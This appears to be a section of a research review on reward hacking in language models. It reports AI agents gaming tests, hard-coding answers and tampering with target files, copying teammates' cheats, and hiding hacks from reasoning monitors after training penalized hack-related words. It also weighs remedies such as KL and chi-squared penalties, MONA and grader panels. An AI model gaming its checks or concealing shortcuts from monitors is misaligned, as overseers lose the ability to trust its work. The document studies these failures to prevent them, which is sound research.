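Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that received no training or reward during the experiments. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received programming problems from Zhong and colleagues' ImpossibleBench in which one test required a wrong answer. Agents were instructed not to treat test inputs specially. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

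In most team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may signal permission, or it may simply show the agent a method that works. Several results support the first:

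- One added sentence, explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. With an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 team agents did.
- A line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
- The odds of cheating were 22 times as high when the record labelled the cheat as accepted as when it labelled the cheat as rejected, reported a reversal or gave no label.

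That last figure makes the change in behaviour seem larger than it is, because odds grow quickly as a probability approaches 100%. For example, a rise from 68% to 96% multiplies the odds by about 11.

Other results support the second explanation. In one experiment, showing lone agents an unattributed piece of cheating code increased the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no further difference. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, which limited the spread of cheating but did not stop it. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats, 59 (34%) cheated anyway. That rate is far below the rates after an accepted cheat and far above the 7% for agents working alone, though these figures come from different experiments.

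Vaid's results are hard to reconcile with the first condition. The agents were neither paid nor updated after acceptance, so nothing rewarded or selected them as training does. One possible reply is that earlier training may have already inclined the models to get tests to pass, and the record then gave them a way to do it. This reply preserves the first condition, but it relies on feedback from before the experiment, which Vaid did not measure.

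Another reply is that the pieces of code are themselves the agents, in John and colleagues' sense. Code spreads when others copy it, and acceptance affects how often they do. Rejection should weaken this selection without ending it, because rejected code stays in the record. Both replies are inferences from the framework. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. Removing them would take away both the method and any sense that cheating is permitted.

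Cheating also spread where the record had no labels. Vaid placed one agent that always cheated in each of several 256-agent networks, where each agent could see six neighbours' code. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. No system had approved the code, but agents could run the visible tests themselves and see that it passed, so the proxy may still have influenced what they copied.

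The habit was less persistent than one learned through training. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, which suggests that the effect depended mainly on the text still available to the model. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

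Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. A lack of opportunity can't easily explain its refusal to cheat, because the record contained a working exploit. As with Zhong and colleagues' results, cheating rates may be lower on tasks where honest work can succeed.

### Learning exploits before and during training

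Seeing an example of an exploit in a shared record can put it within a model's reach for one conversation, but training on such an example can have a lasting effect. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, including a few hacks among the example solutions used for training led several models to hack after reinforcement learning. Some models, however, find exploits without such examples.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two much larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in a varied set of coding environments with loopholes. Both reliably learned to hack, whereas six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly by reinforcement learning did not. The newer models may have known more about exploits from the start, or the varied environments may have included exploits that were easier to find. The two studies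 differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

The learned behaviour also carried over to new environments structured differently from the training ones, and both models sought reward more often than before. This suggests that exploits are not all separate habits. If reinforcing one hack makes others more likely, closing the first loophole a model used may be too late to prevent hacking elsewhere. Vaid cites MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 study of training in Anthropic's production environments as further evidence that hacking can spread to unrelated tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov report in their title that their own models did not become egregiously misaligned, so wider hacking doesn't always bring more serious misbehaviour.

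### Penalizing what a model writes about its shortcuts

Monitors often look for hacking in a model's written reasoning, so penalizing any mention of a shortcut might seem like a natural fix. Google estimated the effect of training on written reasoning from a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026).

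| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes, and the 61% refers to words, not shortcuts. Suppose the number of hacks had risen by 26%, as the features associated with them did. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled and open ones fallen by only about 10%, but an engineer who relied on the word count would have seen a large improvement.

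In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the frequency of words about hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in those words. It is weaker evidence that this pressure caused the rise in hacking, which could have come from the ordinary task reward.

The two conditions explain why penalizing suspicious words in a model's reasoning is a poor remedy. The penalty leaves the task reward and its loopholes in place and adds a second proxy, the absence of those words. A model can satisfy this proxy by behaving honestly (c2) or by hacking without mentioning it in its reasoning (c3). Penalizing the hack itself would weaken the first condition by reducing the reward for hacking, but only for hacks that the engineer can detect.

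### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues built a penalty on their definition of reward hacking, which assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, also called the reference policy. If that correlation is r, their method maximizes

average proxy reward − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit counts p have moved from the reference's counts q:

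χ² = [sum of p²/q] − 1

Dividing by q gives rare behaviour a large penalty. In the coding example, χ² is 1/0.30 − 1, or about 2.3, for a policy that writes only honest programs, and 1/0.01 − 1 = 99 for one that writes only exploits. The corresponding KL divergences are 1.2 and 4.6, so χ² separates the two policies much more strongly.

The penalty's effect can be calculated for the example by treating each kind of program as one action that earns its average reward. The proxy then has a correlation of about 0.96 with the goal under the original policy, even though optimizing it without limit produces only exploits. The penalty's weight is about 0.10. The all-honest policy scores 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the all-exploit policy scores 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, below the untrained policy's 0.25.

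*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* takes the same assumption further. Many different true rewards could have a correlation of r with the proxy, so its method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Let z be the policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference's average. The smallest possible improvement in the true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then

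r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

For the all-honest policy, this guarantees that the goal rises by at least 0.60, compared with its actual rise of 0.70. For the all-exploit policy, the worst case is a fall of 0.30, which is exactly what happens. The policies that maximize each objective are as follows:

| Objective | Honest programs | Exploits | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | 0% | 100% | 0 |
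| Proxy reward with the best KL penalty | 89% | 9% | 0.89 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty | 94% | 6% | 0.94 |
| Worst-case true reward | 96% | 4% | 0.96 |

Finding the best KL penalty requires knowing when the goal peaks, while the last two methods need only the correlation. But the correlation also depends on the goal, and an engineer has to estimate it. A sample of 100 programs has about a 37% chance of containing no exploits. If it contains none, the proxy in this simplified example would look perfect, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

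The researchers tested the worst-case method in five environments. It outperformed Laidlaw and colleagues' method on worst-case reward, as expected, since it optimizes that measure. It also achieved higher average rewards, with less variation, across a wide range of correlations between proxy and goal. This second result is more useful because the true reward is rarely the worst one possible.

These penalties mainly weaken the second condition, by making the penalty for rarely used paths outweigh the reward. The feedback and any loopholes remain. If the reference policy never uses an exploit, χ² is infinite for any policy that does. The same applies to a good method that the reference policy never uses, because the penalty depends only on how common a behaviour was under that policy. Strict penalties therefore suit systems whose behaviour is already good, but they may hold back systems trained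 to find new solutions. They also do little about an exploit that is already common, such as output a under Wahi's proxy B.

### Shortening the horizon

Some hacks need preparation, so a model learns them only if the later reward also reinforces the preparatory steps. Suppose a model first writes tests and then a program, and its reward is the share of those tests that the program passes. The reward averages 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training uses this final reward to update both steps, so it favours trivial tests.

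An engineer can instead train the model on the first step using only a reviewer's immediate judgement of the tests. If the reviewer gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.3, training favours the thorough tests, however much easier the trivial ones would make the next step. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method from 2025, uses this approach. The optimization is myopic because it ignores later rewards, but the reviewer can still consider where a step is likely to lead.

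Of the two conditions, a shorter horizon removes the feedback that reinforces a path to hacking, but leaves the path available. The model can still write trivial tests, but the reward they make easier to earn later no longer reinforces that choice. The theoretical limit in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also points towards shorter horizons, because two world models need enough steps to diverge seriously.

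However, the reviewer's judgement is also a proxy. A model could learn to write tests that look thorough but check very little, and this hack takes only one step. It could also still hard-code answers in the second step. This kind of training also wouldn't favour an unusual first step whose benefits the reviewer doesn't foresee. The method should therefore help most with exploits that span several steps and that a reviewer can recognize early.

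### Using several proxies, or changing them

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary on John and colleagues' paper, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue for a varied and changing population of proxies and agents. They treat an animal's separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, as different proxies for evolutionary fitness. The drives approximate fitness better when they are balanced than when one dominates, as in addiction.

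The commentary's example from machine learning is a population of programs that play rock-paper-scissors against one another. If every program plays rock, a mutant that plays paper takes over, then scissors beats paper, and the population can cycle through the moves without improving. In a diverse population, no single move wins for long, so a program has to find a better strategy. The commentary gives examples and arguments but doesn't measure how much diversity reduces proxy failure.

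This remedy is limited because, as John and colleagues point out, consistent ranking reduces many measurements to one number. But an engineer can still benefit from it, as the coding example shows. Suppose four graders score each program and the reward is their average. An honest program gets 0.8 from each. An exploit gets 1 from each grader it fools and 0 from the rest, so it averages 0.25 if it fools one grader and 0.75 if it fools three. Only an exploit that fools all four scores higher than honest work. The reward is still a single number, but fewer c3 paths lead to a higher reward than honest work does.

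Using the graders in turn may add little beyond averaging their rewards. In the exponential tilt, an output's logit is the sum of its past rewards, so the order of those rewards doesn't matter. After each grader has had an equal turn, the policy is the same as if training had used their average throughout. However, an exploit that fools only one grader can spread during that grader's turn. Rotating quickly limits this by giving the exploit less time to become common.

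All of this depends on the graders making different mistakes, so four graders trained on similar data may be little better than one. Wahi warns that judges on a panel may share a preference, such as one for long answers, and that repeated optimization against the same panel can expose the blind spots they have in common.

Changing a proxy in response to hacking is different from using a fixed rotation of graders. When an engineer adds a test that catches an exploit, the exploit's reward falls, and the average over past graders no longer describes what training will favour next. These repairs weaken the second condition only as fast as the engineer finds exploits. Each repair also changes which of the remaining behaviours earns the most reward, so the engineer has to check the new proxy by observing what the model does after further training against it.

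## Do the two conditions explain more than other accounts do?

Almost every reinforcement learning run meets both of John and colleagues' conditions. Training always rewards outputs according to the proxy, and a language model can nearly always raise an imperfect score without serving the goal. Checking only whether the conditions hold therefore cannot distinguish runs that produce hacking from runs that don't. Both conditions held for all eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly by reinforcement learning, but only two learned to hack.

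The conditions still imply that proxy failure should not occur without feedback or without a c3 path. But engineers rarely work with untrained models or perfect proxies, so they can learn little from this about any particular run.

### Measuring the conditions

The best reply to this objection is that both conditions come in degrees. The exponential tilt shows how the degrees might combine. Let p_e and p_h be the starting shares of an exploit and of honest solutions, let a be the exploit's average reward minus that of honest solutions, and let β be the optimization pressure. After training,

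exploits / honest solutions = (p_e / p_h) × e^(aβ)

The ratio depends on the product of pressure and reward advantage, so it stays at its starting value if either is zero. The exploit becomes more likely than honest work when β exceeds ln(p_h / p_e) / a. In the earlier coding example, that threshold is ln(30) / 0.2, or about 17.

An engineer could estimate these quantities before the main run:

- Starting share: sample many responses from the untrained model and count the known exploits. If an exploit is too rare to appear, the engineer can write one out and compute the probability that the model gives to that text.
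- Reward advantage: score examples of the exploit and of the model's honest attempts with the proxy, and compare the averages.
- Pressure: fix the number of updates, the learning rate and the KL penalty in advance, then record the KL divergence that they produce.

KL divergence alone is an awkward predictor of hacking, because hacking itself contributes to a policy's divergence from its starting point. These estimates also cover only exploits that somebody has thought of, so for an ordinary training run they give a lower bound on the risk.

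### A test that could fail

An experiment could vary the two conditions independently while keeping the same model, coding tasks and planted exploit, and use hidden tests to measure the goal. The researchers would train at several levels of pressure. They would change the exploit's starting share by mixing example hacks into the preliminary training, as Khalifa and colleagues did. They would change its reward advantage by making the exploit fail on a chosen fraction of tasks.

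With honest solutions at 30% of outputs and an average reward of 0.8, the formula predicts these exploit rates, as a share of exploits and honest solutions together:

| Starting share of exploits | Reward advantage | β = 0 | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.2 | 3.2% | 20% | 65% | 99% |
| 0.01% | +0.2 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 1% | 0 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
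| 1% | −0.1 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.06% |

Real networks share parameters between outputs, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. The two conditions would lose support if hacking grew with pressure just as fast when the exploit had no reward advantage. They would also lose support if runs matched on all three quantities still differed far more between models than between repeated runs of one model, because something else, such as the models' dispositions, would then explain most of the variation.

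Existing studies cover parts of this test. When Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of hacks in their examples from 5% to 20%, the rate of hacking rose sooner but levelled off at about the same value. This fits the formula, in which the starting share affects the timing. Thaman's harder tasks probably increased the exploits' advantage, but that study involved no training.

Deng and colleagues' 325 training runs fit the formula less well, because hacking took over later in some models that had hacked more often at the start. The formula can account for this if the exploit had a smaller advantage in those models. But that explanation is easy to offer afterwards, so a proper test has to measure the advantage first.

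### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* divides the phenomenon into at least four mechanisms. The table gives John and colleagues' summary of each mechanism, an example, and the effect one might expect it to have on the goal.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | Likely effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
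| Regressional | The proxy is noisy, so the highest scores are partly luck | Picking the best of many responses with a noisy reward model | Rises, but by less than the proxy |
| Extremal | Optimization leaves the range where proxy and goal were correlated | A reward model that learned from answers of ordinary length favours extremely long ones | Rises, then may fall |
| Causal | An action raises the proxy and breaks its link with the goal | Hard-coding the answers to tests | Falls as such actions replace honest work |
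| Adversarial | The proxy gives other agents a reason to intervene | Website owners adapt to a search ranking | Depends on what those agents want |

John and colleagues argue that all four variants fit their mechanism. The regressional and extremal variants are problems of inference, in which an algorithm moves through fixed data to a region where the proxy is a worse guide. The noise or nonlinearity there has its own causes, which correspond to the causes in their diagram that affect proxy and goal unequally. Once a robot acts on the faulty inference, the failure affects the world too. They regard the causal and adversarial variants as functionally equivalent, because the two differ only in how the proxy gets optimized.

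This unification loses some useful detail. We can't tell from the two conditions whether the goal will keep rising or start to fall. The variants suggest different curves, and the results on light and heavy tails make that difference precise. The causal and adversarial variants may also respond differently to a repair, since an agent that pursues reward can immediately start looking for another way to get it.

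The variants have the opposite weakness, because they sort failures by mechanism but give engineers nothing they could measure in advance to predict which runs will fail. They therefore work better as a supplement to the graded conditions than as a replacement.

### Proxy compression

Wang and colleagues propose a closer rival, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They treat the true reward as a function of many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these features into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score. They attribute reward hacking to this compression, the amplifying effect of optimization, and co-adaptation, in which the evaluator and the policy adjust to each other during training.

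Amplification is close to regulatory feedback. Compression overlaps with path multiplicity, but compression is a property of the score alone. A path also requires an action that the environment permits and training can find. John and colleagues' second condition therefore predicts that limiting which files agents can read will reduce hacking, as it did in Thaman's tests. Compression by itself does not predict this, although Wang and colleagues include attacks on the environment in their classification of hacks.

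Their hypothesis includes two bolder claims. One is that as models become more capable, their hacks escalate from padding the text to faking the reasoning, then to manipulating the evaluator, and finally to tampering with the environment. The small models in Countdown-Code don't fit this order well. Through reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to tamper with the environment by changing the puzzle's target file. The hacks a task allows may matter as much as the model's capability.

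The other claim is that reward hacking is "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". John and colleagues claim only that there is pressure towards failure. The weaker claim better fits the six models that did not learn to hack in Countdown-Code, although they might have learned to with longer training.

Co-adaptation is the hypothesis's most distinctive addition. Engineers sometimes retrain a reward model on the policy's latest outputs, and Wang and colleagues argue that the two models often stabilize their blind spots instead of removing them. John and colleagues' two conditions describe a single proxy and don't include this interaction. But co-adaptation can't be necessary for reward hacking, because models also exploit fixed test scripts.

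### Effort that goes to the measured task

Economists explain why agents neglect what nobody measures with "multitasking" models, in which an employee divides effort between tasks and the employer can reward only what it measures. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) reviews these models. The standard result is that the poorer the measure, the weaker the incentive should be. If the measure is useless, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage.

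This adds a rule for how much pressure to apply, which the two conditions lack. In training, it suggests optimizing less against a poorer reward, which agrees with Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that the KL budget should grow with the amount of preference data. The analogy is imperfect because an employee has limited effort to divide among tasks, while a model can often improve one quality without giving up another.

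### Forces that hold failure back

An account of reward hacking should also explain why many imperfect proxies keep working. John and colleagues list several reasons:

- The proxy may have a direct causal link to the goal, which makes it hard to fake. Biologists call such a signal an index.
- The proxy may inflate and still be informative. If every student's grade rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.
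- The regulator may tolerate some noise.
- The system may collapse once proxy and goal are too far apart, as the Hanoi bounty did.
- Something may select or put pressure on the regulator itself.

The first two have counterparts in training. Passing tests on many fresh random inputs is much closer to an index of a working prime-number algorithm than passing three fixed tests is. Inflation means a rising reward is not in itself evidence of failure, so an engineer has to check whether higher-scoring outputs are still better than lower-scoring ones.

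### The proxy treadmill

When a regulator repairs a failing proxy, agents may find a new way to exploit it, and the regulator then has to repair it again. John and colleagues call this arms race the proxy treadmill, following earlier work by McCoy and Haig on pregnancy in primates and horses. Mothers' bodies used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, mothers came to require more of the mimic, and embryos now produce very large amounts. Mutations also made the mimic last longer in the blood.

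The treadmill has three typical effects. The system is unstable because neither side can settle. The signal escalates as agents produce more of it and regulators demand more. The signal also becomes more elaborate as regulators add criteria, each of which can create new openings for agents.

The likely counterpart in machine learning is a reward function that is patched repeatedly. Suppose the coding example has three exploits that always pass, with starting shares of 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. They would overtake honest solutions at pressures of about 17, 40 and 63. If the engineer blocks the most common exploit at 17 and continues training, the next one takes over after only another 23, because training has already been reinforcing it. If the engineer restarts from the untrained model instead, it takes the full 40. This gives engineers an advantage over mothers, who can't restart evolution.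 But if reinforcing one hack makes similar ones more likely, as Yudelson and Ivanov's results suggest, continuing from the trained model could be even worse than this calculation implies.

On a treadmill, the most effective exploit should keep changing as engineers revise the proxy, whereas co-adaptation should often leave a shared blind spot in place. Recording which exploit works best after each revision would help to distinguish the two. The contrast isn't perfect, because John and colleagues also allow that uninformative proxies can persist. For example, Princeton University's attempt to stop grade inflation failed because no other university followed.

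Wang and colleagues consider ad hoc patches insufficient, and the treadmill is a reason to expect that no single patch will be final. Patching may still help, however. John and colleagues point to a century of moves and countermoves between drug companies and regulators, during which medicines became much safer.

### The proxy cascade

Proxies are often nested, and a proxy at a higher level can limit failures below it. John and colleagues call this the proxy cascade and illustrate it with a company. The market selects companies by profit, management judges the sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by the number of calls they make. Staff can make more calls by cutting each one short, but sales then fall, which gives the department's managers a reason to change the measure. If nobody corrects the problem, the company may go bankrupt.

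Outside evaluation could have a similar effect on AI developers. A developer whose models pass their training tests but fail a customer's or an independent evaluator's tests has a reason to fix the reward. This works only if the outside tests catch failures that the training reward misses and the results have consequences for the developer, such as lost sales or a delayed release.

A developer who chooses models by their outside scores turns those scores into another proxy, though usually under much less optimization pressure. Picking the best of ten models shifts the distribution of candidates by a KL divergence of only about 1.4, according to the formula for best-of-n sampling. Training directly on the outside test would remove this limit on the pressure.

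The cascade also works only as well as its highest level. Braganza argues that market selection limits how far a company's internal proxies can fail, but that no comparable selection acts on the market as a whole. If users prefer a chatbot that flatters them, both the training reward and the market may favour flattery, and competition between developers will not correct it.

### Can an inner motive stop the drift?

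Braganza's own model suggests another constraint, the agents' motivation to serve the goal. In simulations, usually with 100 agents, each agent has an effort level e and a practice angle θ, which describes its way of working. An angle of 0° means working purely for the proxy. The angle γ between proxy and goal describes the proxy's quality, and cos γ is its information. The agent then produces

proxy value = e × cos θ

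goal value = e × cos(γ − θ)

If γ is 45°, work aimed only at the proxy advances the goal at about 71% of the full rate. At 90° it doesn't advance the goal at all, and above 90° it sets the goal back.

Each agent chooses its effort, e, to maximize its satisfaction. It gains g times its goal value, where g is the strength of its intrinsic motive, and loses e² divided by its talent. It also gains or loses depending on whether its proxy value is above a threshold set by the competition. Some agents below the threshold then drop out, and newcomers copy the practice angles of successful agents with small random changes.

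Without an intrinsic motive, selection drives practices towards pure proxy work. With an intrinsic motive (g = 1) and γ at 45°, the drift stopped short of pure proxy work. The stopping point depended mainly on γ and g, while stronger competition mostly made agents reach it faster. When agents could also choose their own practice angle, they settled at an angle about twice as large, so the intrinsic motive had more effect.

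A simplified calculation shows why the drift can stop. Suppose each unit of proxy value is worth 1 to an agent regardless of its rivals, talent is 10, g is 1 and γ is 45°. The agent's best effort is then 5 × [cos(45° − θ) + cos θ]. An agent that works only for the proxy produces a proxy value of about 8.5, one with θ at 11.25° produces about 8.9, and one that works only for the goal produces about 6.0. Working only for the proxy yields the most proxy value per unit of effort, but it gives the agent less reason to make an effort, so a slightly less corrupt agent wins.

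A model's trained dispositions might play the same part as the moral constraints in the simulation, though Braganza warned that an AI "may lack" such constraints. Some current models do seem to have a comparable disposition. In Vaid's experiments, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to copy accepted cheats, but this doesn't show that the disposition would survive training that rewards cheating.

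There are two reasons for doubt. Selection in Braganza's model changes only the agents' practices, not g, whereas a training update can change any parameter, including those that make a model honest. A model also has no obvious counterpart to an employee who gets discouraged and stops trying. In the exponential tilt, a disposition against cheating lowers the exploit's starting share, which delays the exploit but doesn't stop it.

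A KL penalty towards a well-behaved reference policy is a closer counterpart to g, because training doesn't weaken it. In the coding example, a penalty weight of 0.1 corresponds to a pressure of 10 and keeps exploits at about 20% of outputs, however long training lasts. Halving the weight raises this to about 65%. As in Braganza's simulations, the strength of the constraint and the quality of the proxy determine the final level, and further training only brings the model closer to it.

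Researchers could test whether dispositions do more than delay hacking. They would take models that differ in disposition but have similar knowledge of an exploit, train them without a KL penalty, and continue well past the point where the less honest models begin to hack. If the honest models' hacking rate levelled off at a low value while the exploit still yielded more reward, their disposition would be acting like g.

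### Whose goal has failed?

In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) objects that calling something a failure presupposes someone's goal, and that one system's failure is another's success. An addict's drug use is a failure for the person's long-term plans, but the dopamine system is working as it should. Pernu describes such cases as two adaptive control systems, each responding to the other. On this view, one can determine which of them is in control only from the perspective of a larger system that contains both.

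John and colleagues accept that failure is relative to a chosen goal, but they deny that it should always be judged from the larger system's perspective. When a company raises its profits by selling addictive products, for example, they think the individual customers' goals should arguably take priority. They also doubt that Pernu's vocabulary avoids talk of goals, since the target state of a control system amounts to a goal.

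Their own example of artificial sweeteners shows that whether a proxy fails depends on the choice of goal. Sweetness is a proxy for nutritional value, and aspartame tastes sweet but provides almost no nutrition. The proxy fails if the goal is to find energy-rich food, but it works for someone who wants a sweet drink with few calories.

Changing the goal also changes which paths are independent of it. In Pan and colleagues' insulin experiment, giving more insulin belongs to c2 if the goal is to lower health risk, and to c3 if the goal is to lower cost and the extra insulin costs more than it saves.

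Pernu's objection is therefore a reason to state the goal, and how to measure it, before training begins. A researcher who chooses the goal afterwards can count almost any result as a success or a failure. Once the goal is fixed, people may still disagree about whether it was the right one, but they can test a prediction about whether training will advance it.
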